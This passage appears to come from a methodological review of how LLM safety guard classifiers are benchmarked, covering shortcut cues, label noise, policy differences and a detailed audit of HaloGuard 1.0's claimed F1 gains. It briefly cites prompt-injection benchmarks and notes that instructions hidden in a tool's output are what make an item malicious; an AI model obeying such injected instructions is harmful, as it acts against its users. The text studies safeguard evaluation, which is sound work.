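All these checks can find a suspicious cue, but only the contrast pairs show that a classifier depends on it. In Fomin, removing all 14 shortcut features lowered AUC by only 0.1 points. (The main text calls this the pooled AUC, but the appendix gives it as an average over the datasets that contain both labels, from 0.867 to 0.866.) The classifier hardly needed these features because others carried much the same information.

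The share of shortcuts doesn't seem to predict how well a probe does on new data either. When Fomin read the features from the last token of the formatted prompt instead of the end of the user's message, the share of shortcuts rose from 30% to 46%, but average AUC, apparently on held-out datasets, also rose from 0.867 to 0.904. If shortcuts were the main reason for poor results on new data, AUC should have fallen.

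Seven standard remedies failed to close the gap between familiar and held-out datasets. The most informative was removing the 16 directions in the LLM's activations that best identify an example's source. This lowered accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions changed it by 0.02. The effects on single datasets were much larger, with accuracy rising by 21 points on LLMail and falling by 34 on InjecAgent.

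That makes sense if some of the information that identifies a dataset also identifies an attack. For example, an instruction hidden in a tool's output is typical of InjecAgent, and it is also what makes the item malicious. Fomin sensibly doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap, but the results don't rule it out. A classifier could rely on a cue spread over hundreds of features, so that removing 14 would do little.

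Ravuru and Srivastava have a better test of whether a model uses a particular cue:

1. Write the cue as a rule that a computer can check, such as "contains an apology".
2. Confirm that it predicts the label in one half of the data and again in the other half.
3. Take items in which the cue points to the wrong label, and see whether the model gets them wrong more often than items without the cue.
4. Have an LLM edit the cue out while keeping the meaning, and measure how much the model's probability for the label changes.

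The method found ten cues in MNLI. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining, on only six. Neither model used one cue with an odds ratio of 10, which is high enough to worry someone auditing a dataset. For toxicity detection, both models relied on all ten cues that the method found, including mentions of demographic groups, although one cue had too little effect on BERT when edited alone.

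Six of the 100 edits checked no longer had the right label, and removing a phrase can change other things about a text. But the method would be fairly easy to apply to guards, and it requires only their output probabilities.

### Cues that also hold in real traffic

A guard may be right to rely on a cue. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling creates. In its example, a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Waterbirds are more often near water, so the background is useful evidence, even if we would prefer the model to look at the bird. But if only the waterbird photos have a photographer's signature, sampling created that correlation, and the cue disappears when someone else takes the pictures.

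The Chinese sentence about the weather is clearly like the signature, since nobody thinks that most Chinese messages are harmful. Base64-encoded text is a harder case because few people encode a harmless question, so encoding probably is evidence of an attack in real traffic. The HaloGuard developers deliberately removed this cue by encoding harmless prompts as well. That protects programmers who paste in encoded strings, but it may discard some useful evidence.

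A cue that is right on average can still be unfair to the people for whom it is wrong. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained the last layer of their BERT toxicity classifier on data balanced for the cues they had found. When comments were grouped by label and by the identity they mention, accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. The original classifier relied more on the cues and scored 1.6 points higher on average, so reporting only the average would have made it look like the better classifier.

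### What would show that an F1 gain is an artefact

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 safe prompts, and some cue appears in 800 of the harmful ones and 200 of the safe ones. Predicting "harmful" when the cue is present and "safe" when it is absent would give the right label for 80% of the prompts. The old classifier ignores the cue and gets 80% right whether or not the cue predicts the correct label. The new classifier relies on the cue and gets 90% right where it predicts the correct label, but only 60% where it doesn't.

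| Items for which the cue is correct | Old guard's F1 | New guard's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (the benchmark) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 67% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 50% (the cue says nothing about the label) | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The new guard scores four points higher than the old one on the benchmark, but five points lower if half of the prompts with the cue are harmful and half are safe. It is better in real use only if the cue is correct for more than two thirds of real prompts.

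To show that a particular gain is an artefact, four things need to be true:

1. The cue predicts the label in both the training data and the test set.
2. The new guard depends on the cue more than the old one does. If both depend on it equally, it inflates both scores but doesn't explain the difference.
3. The gain shrinks or disappears when both guards are scored on items weighted so that the cue no longer predicts the label.
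4. The cue doesn't hold in a sample of the traffic that the guard is meant for.

The third is the most important, and anyone with both guards' predictions can check it without retraining. If the gain remains, the cue doesn't explain it, however suspicious the cue looks. A drop in F1 on another dataset is much weaker evidence, because that dataset may have a different base rate or safety policy.

The main limit is the number of items with a misleading cue. If these make up a tenth of WildGuardTest, there are about 170 of them, and a guard's accuracy on them has a margin of error of around six points either way. A sample of that size is large enough to detect the kind of reliance in the example, but too small to explain a one-point gain. Writing contrast pairs is the obvious way to get more of these items.

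Confirming one artefact is also much easier than ruling out all of them. Ravuru and Srivastava's method only finds cues that fit a simple rule, and they note that it misses topic and style. A generator's style is a cue to expect in synthetic safety data, so prompts from a different writer are still the better test for a guard trained on such data.

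## Separating label errors and policy differences from missed harm

Even on a test set without artefacts, a guard can gain F1 by repeating the annotators' mistakes. Some labels that look like mistakes are correct under a different safety policy. A prompt counted as missed harm could therefore be a real miss, a label error or a policy difference.

### How wrong labels limit F1

Take a test set with 1,000 items labelled harmful, 100 of them wrongly, and 1,000 labelled safe, 20 of them wrongly. A perfect classifier flags the 920 items that really are harmful. Against the labels, that gives 900 true positives, 100 false negatives and 20 false positives:

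F1 = 1,800 / (1,800 + 100 + 20) = 0.9375

If H items are labeled "harmful", m of them wrongly, and w harmful items are labeled "safe", a perfect classifier gets an F1 of 2(H − m) / (2H − m + w).

A classifier that judges all 120 mislabelled items correctly can't score above 0.9375, however well it does on the rest. A higher score means it repeats some of the label errors.

A guard can easily learn to repeat systematic labeling errors, but random ones are hard to repeat because nothing in the text predicts them. If annotators label every joke about women as harmful, and they also produced the training labels, the guard will learn to do the same. The next table compares an old guard that hasn't learned such errors with a new one that has.

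| Items | Number | Old guard flags | New guard flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, labelled harmful | 900 | 855 | 837 |
| Safe, labelled harmful | 100 | 5 | 70 |
| Safe, labelled safe | 980 | 49 | 49 |
| Harmful, labelled safe | 20 | 19 | 5 |
| F1 against the labels | | 0.892 | 0.925 |
| F1 against the truth | | 0.946 | 0.895 |

The new guard actually misses 78 harmful items, up from 46 with the old one, and flags 119 safe items, up from 54. A paper would still report an F1 gain of 3.3 points, and readers would get no warning because both published scores are below the ceiling.

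Label errors may already limit the F1 that a perfect guard could score on WildGuardTest, where *HaloGuard 1.0* reports 95.9 for its 0.8B model and 96.2 for its 4B model. If 5% of the labels in each class were wrong, a perfect guard would score about 94.4. So either fewer than about 4% of the labels are wrong, or these guards reproduce some of the labeling errors. Even with a majority vote and a check against GPT-4, an error rate that low would be impressive for prompts on which two annotators agreed only about 78% of the time. The developers used WildGuard's training prompts as style examples but say that their own policy determined the labels, so either explanation is possible.

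### HaloGuard's review of its failures

The HaloGuard developers also tried to measure label errors directly. They took 1,420 apparent failures from two rounds of testing on English benchmarks and judged each one against their "constitution", the written policy from which they had generated the training data. Their review found:

- 731 mislabelled items (51.5%);
- 648 real errors by the guard (45.6%);
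- 41 unclear cases (2.9%).

They judged 77% of the apparent misses to be mislabelled, but only 3% of the false alarms. These shares and the totals imply that they reviewed about 930 misses and 490 false alarms. They then corrected the mislabelled items and recalculated the scores.

| Model | Labels | F1 | FPR | Share of harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | Published | 0.909 | 4.3% | 9.5% |
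| 0.8B | Corrected | 0.953 | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| 4B | Published | 0.921 | 3.5% | 9.6% |
| 4B | Corrected | 0.959 | 2.6% | 3.4% |

(Another table in the same report gives the 4B model an FPR of 4.7% and a miss rate of 7.7% on the published labels.)

The developers conclude that most apparent misses are annotation errors. Some of their examples are convincing, such as a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you", which they call a language exercise. But the corrected figures don't follow from the review as described. The developers reviewed 74% of the misses in the latest round. If 77% of those were mislabelled, which is the share they found across both rounds, the miss rate would fall from 9.5% to about 4.3%. To reach the corrected rate of 3.1%, about 94% would have to be mislabelled. The share may have been higher in the latest round than across both, but a gap of about 17 percentage points is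 large.

The fall in FPR is harder to explain. According to the developers, the number of false alarms barely changed, and FPR fell because misses relabeled as safe increased the number of safe items. For this to explain the fall, the number of safe items would have to grow by about a third, which would take roughly five harmful items for every safe one. The seven usual test sets together have more safe prompts than harmful ones.

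A larger pool of safe examples can't raise F1, because the formula doesn't include true negatives. If we start from the 0.8B model's published precision and recall, then set the miss rate to 3.1% and keep the number of false alarms nearly the same, F1 is about 0.944. It reaches 0.953 only if the number of false alarms also falls by a quarter. These calculations are approximate because the published rates are averages over benchmarks, but the correction probably raises F1 by about three points, not four.

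### Errors that a review of failures can't find

The larger problem is that the developers reviewed only items where the guard and the label disagreed. If both called a safe prompt harmful, the prompt still counted as a success. Corrections could turn failures into successes but never the reverse, so the developers are wrong to call the corrected scores a conservative lower bound.

Suppose reviewers check every failure of the two guards in the first table and make no mistakes. The new guard's F1 rises from 0.925 to 0.942, although its true F1 is 0.895. The old guard's rises from 0.892 to 0.949, close to its true 0.946. The review ranks the guards correctly, but it puts the old guard's lead at 0.7 points instead of the true 5.1, because 85 of the new guard's mistakes match the labels and reviewers never see them.

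If about one in twelve of the prompts that both the 0.8B HaloGuard model and the labels mark as harmful were actually safe, the model's corrected F1 would fall from 0.953 back to about 0.91, cancelling the whole correction. That rate is high, but it is possible if annotators tend to label too much as harmful, as the developers believe.

The choice of policy also favours the guard. HaloGuard was trained on data generated from the constitution, so it will tend to follow the constitution where that conflicts with a benchmark's rules. The reviewers will then call the benchmark wrong. If the constitution is more permissive than the benchmarks, most apparent misses would look like label errors, while very few false alarms would. The developers found this pattern and attribute it to cautious annotators.

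Their examples include "Tell me a joke about men" and "Write a plan for world domination". Whether "harmful" is the wrong label for the joke depends on whether the dataset's rules forbid jokes about demographic groups. The same report handles another conflict of this kind by leaving out RTP-LX, a multilingual toxicity benchmark, because HaloGuard looks for harmful requests and an insult aimed at the chatbot is not a request. That is a sensible way to handle a policy difference, but the developers include ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation in the average even though both also label abusive language.

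A review without these problems would hide both the label and the guard's verdict:

1. Collect every item on which the guard and the label disagree, plus a random sample of those on which they agree, both harmful and safe.
2. Shuffle them, and remove the labels and predictions.
3. Have at least two people judge each item under the dataset's own policy, and report how often they agree.
4. Recalculate F1, giving each sampled agreement enough weight to stand for the ones that nobody reviewed.

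Including items on which the guard and label agree in the review would reveal errors they share and help estimate the ceiling on F1. It would also keep reviewers from favouring the guard in doubtful cases. About 450 items that both mark as harmful are enough to measure a 5% error rate to within two percentage points. A comparison of two guards should review each guard's disagreements with the labels, because correcting labels only where one guard disagrees favours that guard.

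### Two other checks of benchmark labels

Mo and colleagues avoided part of this problem when they built GuardZoo. They had three LLMs and human annotators relabel all 32,460 items, not just the ones a guard got wrong, using one list of 15 categories.

The main text doesn't give the number of labels that changed, but the published scores imply a minimum for ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation. Accuracy and F1 together determine the number of true positives. ShieldGemma-9B's scores on these two sources imply about 1,026 true positives among 6,663 items, so at least that many are now labelled harmful, compared with roughly 880 under the original labels. The relabelling therefore made these datasets stricter overall, whereas the HaloGuard developers found the original labels too strict in a group of benchmarks that includes both. The difference may come from GuardZoo's longer list of harms, or from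 judging whole conversations and not just prompts. People who relabel the same data under different rules can reach opposite conclusions about whether the original labels were too strict or too lenient.

Putting all the data under one policy doesn't remove the gap between familiar and unseen datasets either. Qwen3Guard-8B was trained on every GuardZoo source except ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation. Its F1 was 91.3 on test items from the seven training sources and 36.9 on the two held-out sources. The held-out sources have a lower share of harmful items, which explains some of the drop, but the guard also missed at least 65% of the harmful items in them.

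In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) used a system of LLM agents to look for label errors. The system retrieves passages from written policies. One agent then argues that a response breaks them, another defends the response, and a third gives the verdict. The researchers examined cases where the system disagreed with human labels, and give examples of harmful responses that a dataset had labelled safe. In one, a chatbot explains how to treat diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs. In another, it offers to help with fake news meant to cause panic.

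The diabetes example is convincing, although one of the rules cited against it concerns prompts that bypass safeguards, which is unrelated to home remedies. But a few hand-picked examples can't show how common such errors are. Suleymanov and colleagues also reviewed disagreements under their own system's policies, as the HaloGuard developers did. Both audits show that benchmarks contain doubtful labels, but neither gives an error rate that could be used to correct another guard's score.

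### Telling noise from policy

A label is noise if a careful annotator who follows the dataset's own rules would change it. If only someone following different rules would change it, the disagreement is about policy, and both labels can be right. Suleymanov and colleagues give the example of a healthcare company that wants to allow general wellness advice but not diagnoses. A benchmark that forbids all medical advice would label as harmful many of the answers this company wants to allow.

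The ablation of the "controversial" label in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows how much policy can matter. These are F1 scores for the 4B model on prompts:

| Test set | Without the label | Controversial counts as unsafe | Controversial counts as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |

The last two columns come from the same set of predictions by one model. Counting controversial prompts as safe adds 14.7 points on ToxicChat and subtracts 15.6 on Aegis. Random label errors wouldn't produce such large shifts in opposite directions, but a consistent difference in which prompts the datasets label unsafe would. A guard that gains ten points on ToxicChat may therefore have become more permissive without getting better at recognising harm.

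Policy seems to matter less for responses, where the choice of policy changes F1 by at most 6.8 points on any test set. The Qwen Team suggests that some datasets label borderline prompts safe because the chatbot may still answer safely, while others label them unsafe. This disagreement no longer matters once there is a response to judge.

The same report gives a rough comparison with label noise. After building the three-way labels, the Qwen Team used a larger model to clean up errors in the training data and retrained the guard. Average F1 on prompts rose by 0.5 points in strict mode and 1.1 points in loose mode. The cleanup covered training labels, not test labels, but its effect is small next to a 15-point change from policy.

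However, the "controversial" label reflects more than policy differences. The Qwen Team split the training data in half and trained models on each half with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples. Each model then labelled the half it hadn't been trained on, and an item was marked controversial when the models disagreed. These items probably include prompts on which reasonable policies differ, prompts that are hard to classify, and some with wrong labels.

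### Guards that read the policy

If policies differ, one remedy is to give the guard the relevant policy with each prompt. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two open models made for this. They read a policy the user supplies, reason about it and then label the text.

In OpenAI's internal test, a model received several policies at once, and an item counted as correct only if the model gave the right answer under every policy. The larger model got 46.3% of items right, compared with 32.5% for the general-purpose model it was built from. The 46.3% is low partly because the scoring is strict. With five policies, for example, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right for about 47% of items if its errors were independent.

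On public data, the larger model has an F1 of 82.9 on OpenAI Moderation and 79.3 on ToxicChat. Qwen3Guard-8B, which can't take a new policy as input, gets 81.3 and 82.8 in loose mode, so using a written policy has no clear advantage here. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and that reasoning about every message is slow and expensive. It also had to adapt one of its current policies before scoring the 2022 dataset because its rules had changed since then, so a label can be out of date even if it was correct when it was assigned.

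The policy text affects the results. When Suleymanov and colleagues added OpenAI's usage policies to a policy from the industry group MLCommons, F1 rose by 2 to 7 points with both LLMs on each of the three larger test sets. Each sample had only 210 to 450 items, so chance could explain some of these six gains, but probably not all of them.

### Do such guards follow a new policy?

Many trained guards, including Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, have the policy in their instructions, so in principle a user can replace it. *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* (Liu, Baldini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works by comparing five guards with the general-purpose models they were trained from. The comparison used Aegis 2.0, whose categories resemble the guards' training policies, and FinancialRisk, a set of 2,333 prompts with rules specific to finance, such as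 one on impartiality. Each cell in the table gives the guard's F1, then the general-purpose model's.

| Guard | Familiar policy (Aegis 2.0) | New policy (FinancialRisk) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 0.73 / 0.72 | 0.58 / 0.54 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 0.77 / 0.83 | 0.65 / 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 0.84 / 0.82 | 0.65 / 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.70 / 0.80 |
| Granite-Guardian-8B | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.83 / 0.86 |

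On the new policy, four of the five guards do worse than the models they came from. Safety training seems to have made them worse at following unfamiliar rules. The fifth guard does not do worse, but this is little evidence of success because the 1B general-purpose model it came from flags almost everything.

Comparing a guard model with its base model on the same data is better evidence than the drop from one dataset to the other, which partly reflects a lower share of harmful prompts. (The introduction mentions a drop of more than 24 points, but the largest in the results table is 19.) The threshold could still explain some of the difference between the guard and base models. ShieldGemma-2B has a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.48 on FinancialRisk, so flagging more prompts might raise its F1 considerably. The threshold is a less likely explanation for Llama-Guard-3-8B, which has about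 the same precision as its base model (0.80 against 0.79) but 28 points lower recall.

Liu, Baldini and colleagues propose a remedy called Augmented Policy Training, which varies the policy during training so that the guard can't memorise it. One method deletes one to five categories at random from the policy. In the other, an LLM rewrites the rules so that a prompt that used to be allowed now breaks them, and the label changes to match. These are the F1 scores on FinancialRisk:

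| Training | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| None (general-purpose model) | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Ordinary training on Aegis 2.0 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Augmented Policy Training | 0.83 | 0.80 |

The small Llama model improves by 12 points over ordinary training, and extra copies of the ordinary training data don't produce the same gain (0.67). Gemma only returns to about its original performance, though its F1 on the familiar policy rises from 0.82 to 0.87. So the method prevents most of the damage from safety training, but there is little evidence that it makes an already capable model better at applying new rules.

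It also never trains the guard on a policy that permits what an earlier one prohibited, which is what the healthcare company needs. The rewritten rules always forbid something that used to be allowed, and when the researchers delete categories, they make sure that a harmful prompt still breaks at least one rule. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on image guards, covers changes in both directions. Its training data contains 1,908 groups, each pairing an image with one policy that blocks it and one that allows it.

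Other results suggest that guards carry over well only to rules similar to those they trained on. In *UniGuard* (2026), adding policies from PolicyGuardBench's training split raised a small guard's score on that benchmark from 64.78 to 70.26, with only minor gains on two others. Wen and colleagues report a more encouraging result for their web-agent guard. When they held out one of five website types, F1 averaged 90.9, only two to three points below the result on familiar types. They take this as evidence against artefacts, but the same LLM wrote the rules for all five types, so the held-out rules probably covered a new subject in a familiar style.

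Another good test would be to pair the same prompt with two opposite policies. A guard that ignores the policy gets only one of the two cases right, however well it applies its original rules, as with a guard that ignores the difference between the prompts in a contrast pair.

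## Auditing a published gain and reporting one's own

Astroware released HaloGuard 1.0-4B in July 2026 and claims an average F1 of 92.1 for prompt harm, 5.1 points above the best baseline in its table. The claim is good to audit because the weights are public and the developers published many details. The scores below come from the model card, Astroware's *HaloGuard 1.0-4B*, except those for Qwen3Guard-8B's loose mode, which the card leaves out.

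| Test set | HaloGuard 1.0-4B | Best baseline listed | Lead | Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 87.4 | 81.0 (NemoGuard) | 6.4 | 81.3 | 6.1 |
| Aegis | 88.0 | 91.4 (Qwen3Guard-8B) | −3.4 | 76.0 | 12.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 89.2 | 86.8 (NemoGuard) | 2.4 | 82.5 | 6.7 |
| ToxicChat | 84.5 | 75.6 (NemoGuard) | 8.9 | 82.8 | 1.7 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100.0 | 100.0 (PolyGuard-Qwen) | 0.0 | 97.4 | 2.6 |
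| HarmBench | 99.2 | 100.0 (Qwen3Guard-8B) | −0.8 | 98.5 | 0.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 96.2 | 88.9 (Qwen3Guard-8B) | 7.3 | 85.6 | 10.6 |
| Mean | 92.1 | 87.0 (PolyGuard-Qwen) | 5.1 | 86.3 | 5.8 |

The averages are correct. About three quarters of HaloGuard's 5.1-point lead over PolyGuard-Qwen comes from the two benchmarks with permissive labels, OpenAI Moderation (13.3 points ahead) and ToxicChat (13.0 points ahead). Switching modes changes Qwen3Guard-8B's score on these benchmarks by 12 to 14 points, so the baselines' settings matter a lot.

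### Where the baseline scores came from

All 56 baseline scores in the table, for eight guards on seven test sets, match the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* to the decimal. HaloGuard's developers almost certainly copied them, since rerunning eight guards would have changed at least a few digits. Copying the scores means that nobody ran HaloGuard and its competitors under the same conditions.

HaloGuard's developers copied only Qwen3Guard's strict-mode scores into their table and didn't label the mode there. In loose mode, Qwen3Guard scores 82.8 on ToxicChat, which cuts HaloGuard's lead on that benchmark from 8.9 points to 1.7. The Qwen Team's average of 90.0, which uses the better mode on each benchmark, would cut the overall lead from 5.1 points to 2.1.

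Both comparisons are somewhat unfair to HaloGuard. Choosing loose mode for ToxicChat requires knowing the scores in advance, and the same mode scores only 76.0 on Aegis. The 90.0 average uses the better mode on each benchmark, while HaloGuard apparently used one setting throughout. If HaloGuard could also choose between its current threshold and a second one on each benchmark, its scores would not fall, so it would lead by at least 1.7 and 2.1 points if the published scores are right. With one setting per guard, HaloGuard leads Qwen3Guard-8B by 5.8 points, whichever mode Qwen3Guard-8B uses.

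HaloGuard also does well on both permissive and strict benchmarks, which is some evidence of a real improvement. It scores 84.5 on ToxicChat and 88.0 on Aegis. Qwen3Guard-8B scores 82.8 and 76.0 in one mode and 68.9 and 91.4 in the other, so neither mode does well on both.

### Whether the test sets match

The model card for Astroware's earlier guard, *Halo4B-guard-alpha*, gives some clues about the test sets. Astroware made that guard by fine-tuning Qwen3Guard-4B and compared the two like for like on the seven benchmarks. The average gain was 0.8 points.

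The card gives precision, recall and FPR for each benchmark, which is enough to work out the size of several test sets. ToxicChat had 362 harmful and about 4,720 safe prompts, so Astroware used all 5,083 rather than the usual 2,853. Aegis had 869 items, compared with 359 in the WildGuard paper. Recall on HarmBench was exactly 98.5%, which is impossible with the usual 239 prompts.

If the developers tested HaloGuard 1.0 on the same files, three columns of their table compare scores on different data. This wouldn't necessarily favour HaloGuard. The additional ToxicChat prompts are all labelled safe, so they can only add false alarms, which lower F1. For Aegis, it's hard to say whether the difference in data helps or hurts HaloGuard, and the 3.4-point deficit there may mean little.

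In Astroware's own run, Qwen3Guard-4B scored an F1 of 81.9 on ToxicChat, close to its published loose-mode score of 82.8, but the HaloGuard table lists the same model at 69.5. HaloGuard 1.0-4B leads the 81.9 score by 2.6 points. This is probably the closest available estimate of a like-for-like gain on ToxicChat, and the two guards are about the same size.

### Error rates that don't agree

The developers deserve credit for publishing false positive and miss rates, since many papers give only F1. But the technical report contains four different pairs of English error rates for the 4B model.

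| Where the figures appear | FPR | Miss rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the main results | 4.7% | 7.7% | 92.1 |
| Uncorrected scores, beside the corrected ones | 3.5% | 9.6% | 92.1 |
| English reference in the multilingual discussion | 2.4% | 2.3% | 97.3 |
| English row of the multilingual table | 16.1% | 0.3% | 90.3 |

The first two rows should describe the same results, but they lead to different conclusions about what the 4B model adds over the 0.8B model. The 0.8B model has an FPR of 4.3% and a miss rate of 9.5%. In the first row, the 4B model catches more harm than the 0.8B model and raises slightly more false alarms. In the second row, it misses about as much harm and raises fewer false alarms. The developers draw the first conclusion in their results section and the second in their abstract.

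Astroware points out two FPR figures on the model card that it couldn't reconcile, and recommends checking the internal logs. The mismatch could come from a different threshold, a different version of the model, or a copying error.

The averages may also include test sets for which FPR is undefined. The card for the earlier guard lists an FPR of 0 on SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, which contain no safe prompts. If the 4.7% is an average over seven benchmarks that includes two such zeros, the average over the other five is 6.6%.

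### PolyGuardPrompts and the English false alarms

The FPR of 16.1% is the most serious discrepancy because it seems to come from the same prompts as the 96.2 on WildGuardTest. The multilingual results use PolyGuardPrompts, a 17-language benchmark that Kumar, Jain and colleagues made from the test split of WildGuardMix (*PolyGuard*, 2025). GPT-4o translated the 1,725 English items, then criticised and revised its translations, which keep the labels of the English originals. The download page, ToxicityPrompts' *PolyGuard*, lists 29,300 rows, which fits 17 × 1,725 = 29,325.

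Kumar and colleagues also had human annotators check 50 items per language, drawn from the training and test data. They gave the translations an average quality score of 81 out of 100. Their majority verdicts on the English and translated versions nearly always matched, so translation rarely changed whether a prompt seemed harmful. Hindi had the highest quality score of all 16 translated languages. Poor translation is therefore unlikely to explain the 4B model's FPR of 60.7% on what is probably the Hindi part.

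The developers call their table by language group an internal evaluation, separate from PolyGuardPrompts, and find it reassuring that the 0.8B model gets an average F1 of 86.1 on both. A simpler explanation for the match is that both figures come from the same test. The table's averages are consistent with the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts, and its error rates imply that about 43% of the prompts are harmful, compared with 44% in WildGuardTest.

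If the English row does use the WildGuardTest prompts, the two results are incompatible. With 754 harmful and 945 safe prompts, an F1 of 96.2 allows at most 60 false alarms, an FPR of 6.3%, even if the guard misses no harmful prompts. The other result, an FPR of 16.1%, means about 152 false alarms. The 0.8B model's results are also incompatible, because its F1 allows an FPR of at most 6.8% and the other result gives 22.1%.

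There are several possible explanations:

- **The thresholds differed.** A lower threshold would raise the FPR and reduce the misses, and the miss rate in the English row is only 0.3%.
- **The models differed.** The developers ran PolyGuardPrompts at every major stage of training, so the two results may come from different stages. The 4B model card has a leftover paragraph with an average multilingual FPR of 1.6%, although its own table gives 19.2%. At least two sets of multilingual results therefore exist.
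- **The labels differed.** Kumar and colleagues used several LLMs to assign categories of harm and settle conflicts, which may have changed some of the harmful and safe labels as well. But about 90 prompts would have to go from harmful to safe, which would lower the harmful share to about 39% unless other labels changed in the opposite direction.
- **The prompts differed.** The English row may come from another dataset after all. The 26 items that WildGuardTest users often drop are too few to explain the gap.

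The published figures don't show which explanation is right. The answer matters because an F1 of 90.3 on WildGuardTest would cut the lead there from 7.3 points to 1.4, and the average lead from 5.1 to 4.2. The weights are public, so anyone can run the model on the English prompts from both datasets at a few thresholds and count the false alarms.

### What entered training, and what guided it

HaloGuard's developers used training prompts from ToxicChat, Aegis, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuard as style examples and sometimes as difficult training examples. This probably helps less than training on a benchmark's own labels, but it means the four test sets aren't unseen datasets for this guard. The same applies to XSTest, which isn't among the seven. The pool contains nearly 21,000 records under the name XSTest, although the original has 450 prompts and no training split.

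The developers say they never train on the benchmarks' evaluation splits, but they also say they used changes in the PolyGuardPrompts error rates to adjust the mix of training data. PolyGuardPrompts therefore served as a validation set. Because it consists of WildGuardTest and its translations, the developers were partly fitting their training data to WildGuardTest too. This could have raised the 96.2 even if no test prompts entered the training set.

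The paper wrongly calls PolyGuardPrompts a true out-of-distribution test on the grounds that its own data and the benchmark share no English source. The paper's style examples include WildGuard's training prompts, which mostly came from the same generator as the test prompts.

It is also unclear how HaloGuard's developers used the main benchmarks. When they reviewed the model's failures, they described its real errors as valid training signal, but they don't explain whether this meant training on those prompts, writing new ones like them, or just noting weaknesses. Training on the prompts would contradict their statement about evaluation splits. Writing similar ones would be a legitimate way to improve a product, but the next score on the same benchmark would no longer be a clean test result.

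Without the four related benchmarks, only OpenAI Moderation, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench remain. Older guards already score close to 100 on the last two, so only OpenAI Moderation leaves much room for improvement. HaloGuard leads the best listed baseline there by 6.4 points. The lead falls to 5.3 points against ShieldGemma-9B, whose score of 82.1 appears in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* but was left out by HaloGuard's developers. This lead is the best evidence for the claimed gain, but it comes from one dataset, and the developers saw results on it during development.

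### Thresholds and chance

Astroware gives three different accounts of the threshold. The technical report describes a separate threshold for each label, calibrated on held-out data. The card for the smaller model, *HaloGuard 1.0-0.8B*, gives a single threshold of 0.65 for all the reported results. The 4B card gives a threshold of 0.50 for the same 0.8B results.

None of these accounts identifies the data used to make the choice. If the developers used a held-out part of their own corpus, the scores are fair in this respect. If they used the seven benchmarks, HaloGuard had an advantage over baselines that ran at their default settings.

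The results tables don't include confidence intervals or the variation between training seeds. If we assume that each guard has about as many misses as false alarms, we can roughly estimate which leads are larger than the chance variation from the choice of test prompts.

| Lead | Size | Larger than chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Over Qwen3Guard-8B on WildGuardTest | 7.3 points | Yes, with a margin of error of at most about 2 points |
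| Over NemoGuard on ToxicChat | 8.9 points | Yes, with a margin of about 4.5 points even if the guards' errors are unrelated |
| Over ShieldGemma-9B on OpenAI Moderation | 5.3 points | Yes, with a margin of about 3.3 points on the same assumption |
| Over Qwen3Guard-8B in loose mode on ToxicChat | 1.7 points | Only if the two guards share nearly 90% of their mistakes |

So chance is not the main problem with the large leads. A confidence interval can't correct for a copied baseline, a different test file or a test set that guided development, and adding more prompts to the test set doesn't reduce those errors.

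HaloGuard 1.0-4B is probably better than the older guards on these benchmarks, but the 5.1-point gain is not a reliable estimate of how much better. The 8.9-point gain on ToxicChat comes mostly from omitting Qwen3Guard's loose mode, and the 7.3-point gain on WildGuardTest conflicts with the developers' own multilingual results.

Other papers should still copy several of the technical report's practices. It puts the uncorrected scores next to the corrected ones, so readers who doubt the developers' review of failures can use the uncorrected scores. It publishes the very high FPRs for some languages instead of only a multilingual average. It also describes the training data in enough detail for an outsider to find the overlaps.

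### When two scores are comparable

The library any-guardrail, from Mozilla.ai, has a simple rule that would have prevented most of these problems. Its documentation, *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, treats two scores as comparable only if five things match:

- the dataset revision;
- the label mapping, which turns the original labels into harmful and safe;
- the metric;
- the threshold policy, such as a fixed 0.5 or the best threshold on the test set;
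- the harness, the software that runs the guards and calculates the scores.

The software groups scores by these five properties and ranks them only within each group. It also records where each number came from, marks guards that were trained on the dataset, and shows a missing score as a dash rather than a zero.

Under this rule, HaloGuard's scores and the copied baselines couldn't appear in one ranking, because the harness differs, the threshold policy probably differs, and the dataset revision may differ for at least three benchmarks. The rule would also split up most of the results tables in this field. It seems too strict when one guard leads by 40 points, but reasonable for gains under about ten. GPT-4's score on WildGuardTest differed by 8.2 points between two papers that ran it differently.

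Artificial Analysis shows that a like-for-like comparison is practical. It ran every model on the same 7,232 prompts, followed each developer's documented format, and published its instructions, which contained no dataset names or hints about the labels.

The rule marks training overlap but doesn't adjust for it, so a guard trained on a benchmark can still rank above one that wasn't. It also doesn't account for chance, and two scores that match on all five properties can still differ by less than the margin of error.

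### Testing on real data

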